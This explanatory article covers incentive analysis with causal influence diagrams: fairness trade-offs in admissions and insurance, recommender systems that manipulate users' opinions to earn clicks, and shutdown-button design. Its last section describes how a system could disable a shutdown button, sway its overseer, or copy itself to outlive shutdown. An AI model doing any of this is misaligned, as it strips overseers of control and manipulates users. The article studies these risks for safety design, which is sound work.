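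Now suppose there are 200 applicants for 100 places. The majority group has 60 high scorers and 40 low scorers, and the underrepresented group has 40 high scorers and 60 low scorers. (The groups are equal in size here, but the second is underrepresented among the college's current students.) High scorers graduate with probability 0.8 and low scorers with probability 0.4. On average, the lottery admits 50 students from each group, and 60 of the 100 admitted students graduate. The college could instead admit 40 high scorers from the majority group, and all 40 high scorers and 20 low scorers from the underrepresented group. It would then expect 72 graduates and have 60 students from the underrepresented group, which is better than the lottery for every value of λ.

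This result goes further than the theorem about response incentives. A response incentive means that fairness lowers utility under one objective, whereas here a single alternative is better under a whole family of objectives. But those objectives depend only on which applicants the college admits and how likely they are to graduate. Someone who thinks it wrong for a student's race to affect the decision, even if the results are good, does not have an objective of this form. The argument is much stronger against people who support counterfactual fairness because they expect it to produce more graduates or a more diverse class.

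The measured loss in accuracy from requiring fairness also depends on whether the outcome data are accurate. In the accident example, a fair predictor that forecasts 0.08 for everyone would do worse than the optimal predictor on the recorded accidents. But the true risk is 0.10 in both districts, and the fair predictor would be closer to it, with an average squared distance of 0.0004 compared with 0.0008 for the optimal predictor.

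## What a designer can change

A university that finds a response incentive on race can change the model's inputs or how it scores the model. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes analysis of a causal diagram as descriptive because it identifies the incentives a system already has. But a designer can also redraw the diagram and apply the test again to see what a change could do before training a new model.

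### Removing the proxy

Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the high school from the grade predictor. The only remaining input is gender, which is not requisite, so race can no longer have a response incentive. The optimal policy is now the best fair one, a forecast of 0.55 for everyone. Its squared error is 0.2475, 10 per cent higher than before, but this understates the loss because the university can't use identical forecasts to choose among applicants.

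The designer has to rerun the test after removing an input, because other inputs may become requisite. Suppose the model also receives each student's neighbourhood, which affects their grade only through the school they attend:

```
race → neighbourhood → high school → education → grade → accuracy
neighbourhood → predicted grade → accuracy
high school → predicted grade
```

When the model receives the school as an input, the neighbourhood is redundant because the school blocks the path from neighbourhood to grade. If the university withholds the school, that path opens and the neighbourhood becomes requisite, so the diagram again admits a response incentive on race, this time through the neighbourhood.

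Suppose 90 per cent of students live in the neighbourhood associated with their race, and 87.5 per cent attend the school associated with their neighbourhood. The school still matches race for 80 per cent of students, as before. If the university ignores the school, its best forecasts are 0.6625 for one neighbourhood and 0.4375 for the other, and the squared error is about 0.235. The average forecasts for the two races are still 0.64 and 0.46, so the university loses some accuracy without narrowing the gap. Changing a student's race would now alter the forecast by 0.225 for at least 80 per cent of students, compared with 0.3 for at least 60 per cent before.

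Value of information can warn a designer that a model would benefit from knowing race. If the model has neither school nor neighbourhood as an input, knowing race would reduce its error from 0.2475 to 0.2394. Everitt and colleagues note that in practice a model may gain this knowledge through unanticipated correlations between race and its other inputs. A new input could therefore be useful to the model just because it is correlated with race.

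### Showing the attribute

The insurer who priced by car colour could remove the effect of race by adding race as an input. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, studied when this works in models that need not be linear. They measured unfairness by *introduced total variation*, the amount by which the gap between groups in the predictions exceeds the gap in the true outcomes:

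ITV = |E(Ŷ | a₁) − E(Ŷ | a₀)| − |E(Y | a₁) − E(Y | a₀)|

Here Ŷ is the prediction, Y is the outcome, and a₀ and a₁ are the two groups.

In one example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test, using only whether their degree is in maths or statistics. 80 per cent of men have maths degrees, and 80 per cent of women have statistics degrees. Maths graduates pass with probability 0.51 and statistics graduates with probability 0.49, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. Under squared error, the optimal forecasts are 0.51 and 0.49, which reproduce that gap. But if the employer wants a yes-or-no forecast and scores it as right or wrong, the best model predicts that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail. The gap between men and women is then 0.6, so the introduced total variation is 0.588 (0.6 minus 0.012).

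Ashurst and colleagues proved that, in many diagrams, squared error creates no incentive for such amplification. The theorem also covers any other loss for which the expected outcome, given the inputs, is an optimal forecast. With such a loss, a diagram can admit an incentive to introduce variation only if the attribute is not an input and the inputs do not d-separate it from the utility. In other words, the attribute must be one that could improve the model's predictions if added as an input.

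A group's average forecast equals its average outcome if the inputs include the attribute, or if the attribute gives no further information about the outcome once the inputs are known. In either case, E(Y | inputs) = E(Y | inputs, a). The average forecast for group a is E[E(Y | inputs) | a], which then equals E(Y | a), the group's average outcome. In the original grade predictor, race gives no further information once the school is known, so the forecasts and the actual pass rates have the same gap of 0.18.

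Ashurst and colleagues illustrate the remaining case with a music course. A model uses the result of a first test to predict whether a student will pass the final test. The first test is biased against talented women:

```
gender → first test ← aptitude → final test → accuracy
first test → forecast → accuracy
```

There are equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group have high aptitude. High-aptitude students pass the final test with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.05. All high-aptitude men pass the first test, but only 90 per cent of high-aptitude women do. Low-aptitude students of either gender pass it with probability 0.05.

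Men and women do equally well in the final test, so the true gap is zero. But the first test is a collider between gender and aptitude, and a student who failed it is more likely to be talented if she is a woman. Since the model doesn't know the student's gender, it can't make that adjustment. The optimal forecasts under squared error are:

| First test | Student | Gender hidden | Gender shown |
|---|---|---|---|
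| Failed | Man | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Failed | Woman | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Passed | Man | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Passed | Woman | 0.905 | 0.903 |

(The paper's table prints 0.01 for men who failed when gender is shown, and 0.703 for women who passed when it is hidden. The stated probabilities give 0.05 and 0.905.)

With gender hidden, the average forecast is about 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women, so the model introduces a gap of about 0.04. With gender shown, both averages are 0.5 and the gap disappears. The squared error also falls slightly, from 0.0860 to 0.0851. Removing the first test would close the gap too, but the model would then forecast 0.5 for everyone, and its squared error would rise to 0.25.

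The better group averages do not make the forecasts counterfactually fair. A talented woman who fails the first test gets a forecast of about 0.14 when the model is given her gender. Had she been a man, she would have passed, and her forecast would have been about 0.91. Women who pass also get slightly lower forecasts when the model is given their gender, and Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that talented women among them may think this unfair.

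Showing gender makes the forecasts less fair by the strict counterfactual standard. Suppose gender affects the first test only for talented students. Changing a student's gender then alters the forecast for 5 per cent of students when gender is hidden, but for all students when it is shown, because no forecast for a man then equals any forecast for a woman. Most of these changes are small, but counterfactual fairness counts a change of any size as a violation.

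The insurer avoids this problem because colour and race together determine a driver's aggression exactly, whereas a test result and a gender give only a probability of high aptitude. The theorem therefore extends the insurer's result to nonlinear models for group averages, but not for individuals.

The theorem does not cover a yes-or-no prediction scored as right or wrong. If the course admits everyone with a forecast above 0.5, it admits exactly the students who passed the first test, whether or not gender is an input to the model, and the gap is 0.05. Ashurst and colleagues note that admitting each student with a probability equal to their forecast would preserve the result. Some decisions, such as how much to pay an insurance customer, need neither a threshold nor random selection.

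Giving a model the sensitive attribute can also make its predictions less fair if the outcomes used for training are themselves unfair. In another example from the paper, a model learns to imitate prejudiced reviewers who score job applicants. The reviewers give maths and statistics degrees the same base score of 5, but add 1 for men and subtract 1 for women. As before, 80 per cent of mathematicians are men and 80 per cent of statisticians are women. A model that sees only the degree gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4, so it penalises statisticians because most of them are women. The average gap between men and women is 0.72. If the model also received gender, it would stop penalising statistics but would give every man 6 and every woman 4, raising the gap to 2. Introduced total variation would be zero, because the model would reproduce the reviewers' prejudice exactly.

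To find out how often optimal models introduce variation, Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six variables, 1,000 that met the graphical conditions for right-or-wrong scoring and 1,000 that met the stricter conditions for losses such as squared error. Introduced total variation exceeded 0.01 in 20 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second. These results changed little with the number of variables or the density of the graph. They show that optimal models can introduce variation without carefully chosen probabilities. They are not estimates of how common the problem is in practice, because randomly chosen probabilities may look nothing like those in admissions or insurance.

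### Changing the objective

Sometimes the designer can remove a response incentive by scoring the model against a better outcome. The car-accident predictor responds to race because address affects how many accidents officials record. If the insurer could score the forecasts against all accidents, recorded or not, address would no longer be requisite in that diagram. An optimal model could forecast 0.10 in both districts, and race would have no response incentive. In this case the model can be fair without losing accuracy, but the insurer has to find a way to count the accidents that officials missed.

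Carey and colleagues also used changes of objective to deal with *control incentives*, which concern the variables that a decision affects. The grade predictor can't have a control incentive on race, since its forecasts have no effect on anyone's race. A social media recommender, however, can affect its users' opinions. In their example, it chooses posts to maximise clicks:

```
original opinions → model of opinions → posts
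original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks
posts → influenced opinions
posts → clicks
```

The recommender may find it profitable to change users' opinions if, for instance, more emotional users click more predictably.

To define the incentive, split the decision into two copies, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. X has a control incentive if, under every optimal policy, changing the first copy alone can change expected utility for some combination of inputs. In symbols, there is some alternative decision d for which

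E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

where X_d is the value X would have under decision d. A diagram admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to the utility. The path posts → influenced opinions → clicks meets this condition.

The designer can't stop posts from influencing opinions but can stop the influenced opinions from affecting the objective. Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for *predicted* clicks, based on a model of the user's original opinions:

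```
model of opinions → predicted clicks ← posts
posts → influenced opinions ← original opinions
```

Influenced opinions no longer lead to the utility, so they can't have a control incentive.

A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, gives an example of how this helps. A recommender lines up five posts, and the user sees each later post only after clicking on the one before it. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a panda post with probability 0.4, but clicking on one panda post makes them fond enough of pandas to click on all the later ones. Five panda posts then produce 5 × 0.4 = 2 expected clicks, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts, so a recommender that maximises actual clicks chooses pandas. If the objective assumes that opinions stay the same, the expected clicks for five panda posts fall to about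 0.66, and the recommender chooses cats.

The click predictions must leave out the effect of changed opinions, which is hard to arrange. Carey and colleagues suggested training the prediction model on users who had each seen only one post, but the same commenter replied that this would severely limit the training data. In the revised theory, Carey defines the objective as the clicks a user would give if they had instead seen inert posts that left their opinions unchanged. Nobody can observe those clicks directly, but Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues (2022) showing that, under certain assumptions, they can be inferred from gradual shifts in users' behaviour.

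### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the redesigned objective can fail even when the diagram is right. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players in order to sell them weapons. A longsword and an expensive mace are equally good, and new players know this. But a player who loses to someone with a mace comes to overrate maces and buys one. The designer therefore rewards the system for the purchases a player would make if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

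The difficulty is that players who face a mace also learn how to use one. The system only ever sees players who have both kept their original ranking and learned about swords, or who have both come to prefer maces and learned about maces. It needs to predict what a player would buy with the original ranking and knowledge of maces, which never occurs. Two models of players fit the data equally well:

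| Ranking | Knowledge | Purchase if ranking matters | Purchase if knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sword | Longsword | Longsword |
| Prefers mace | Mace | Mace | Mace |
| Original (never observed) | Mace | Longsword | Mace |

The new objective works if the system learns the first model. If it learns the second, it keeps matching players with mace-wielding opponents. Knowledge then acts as a proxy for the ranking, much as the high school acts as a proxy for race.

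More data may not help much, because the few players who combine the original ranking with knowledge of maces, if there are any, may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman mention an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then treat every player as if they were that artist.

The 2020 paper had warned that the absence of a control incentive means little in practice if other variables act as proxies. Replying to the post, Carey and colleagues agreed that a system may still influence a variable as a side effect, especially if the variable is correlated with the utility. They said the control incentive was meant to capture a system's instrumental goals, and renamed it the *instrumental control incentive*. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* gives the same reason for the new name. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous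 than a side effect, because the system can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

The renaming makes the claim more precise but does not fix the recommender. The path criterion remains correct for the objective the designer intended, but the data may not determine that objective's value in situations that never occur. A designer could also hold the player's knowledge fixed in the objective, and then any other variable that the choice of opponent affects. The commenter points out, however, that each such step makes the system worse at selling weapons, and that choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

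### General techniques

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the recommender's redesign. The designer marks part of the world, such as users' opinions, as delicate and trains the system to maximise only the effects of its actions on reward that do not pass through the delicate part. This removes the instrumental control incentive, but it does not train the system to avoid changing the delicate part. If every available post changes opinions, the recommender will change them whatever its objective is.

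*MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to systems that take many actions in sequence. An ordinary reinforcement learning system has a control incentive on every state and reward that follows an action, because they all lie on paths to its objective. MONA instead trains each action on its immediate reward and an approval score. The system then has control incentives on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval score, but not on later states or rewards.

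The 2025 revision adds the *impact incentive* to cover side effects. A variable has one if optimal behaviour will influence it, whether or not doing so helps the system earn utility. Carey connects it with *impact measures*, which other researchers had proposed to limit a system's effects on its surroundings. A designer who wants opinions to stay as they are needs to rule out an impact incentive, which is a stronger requirement than ruling out an instrumental control incentive.

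### Responses that a designer wants

A designer who adds a shutdown button needs to create a response incentive. Suppose a system gets a reward of 10 for continuing its task and 0 for shutting down, whether or not anyone has pressed the button. It will ignore the button. If the designer raises the reward for shutting down after a press to 11, every optimal policy responds to the button, but the system now gains by getting someone to press it. A reward of exactly 10 removes that gain, but it also removes the response incentive, because ignoring the button is then optimal too. A better design gives 10 for shutting down after a press and 0 for continuing after one. Every optimal policy then responds, and the system gains nothing by influencing whether anyone presses the button. The designer must know how much reward the task would have produced.

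Even then, a response incentive is a weak guarantee. It requires only that the button change the decision in some way, so a system that reacted to the button by disabling it would also count as responding. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that the graph can show whether a system has an incentive to respond, but not whether it will respond appropriately. Carey's thesis adds conditions under which a system in what he calls *shutdown games* is certain not to harm its overseer: the system obeys shutdown instructions, it acts cautiously, and the overseer is vigilant. Obedience alone is not enough, because a system might influence whether the overseer gives the instruction, or make copies of itself that keep running after it has shut down.
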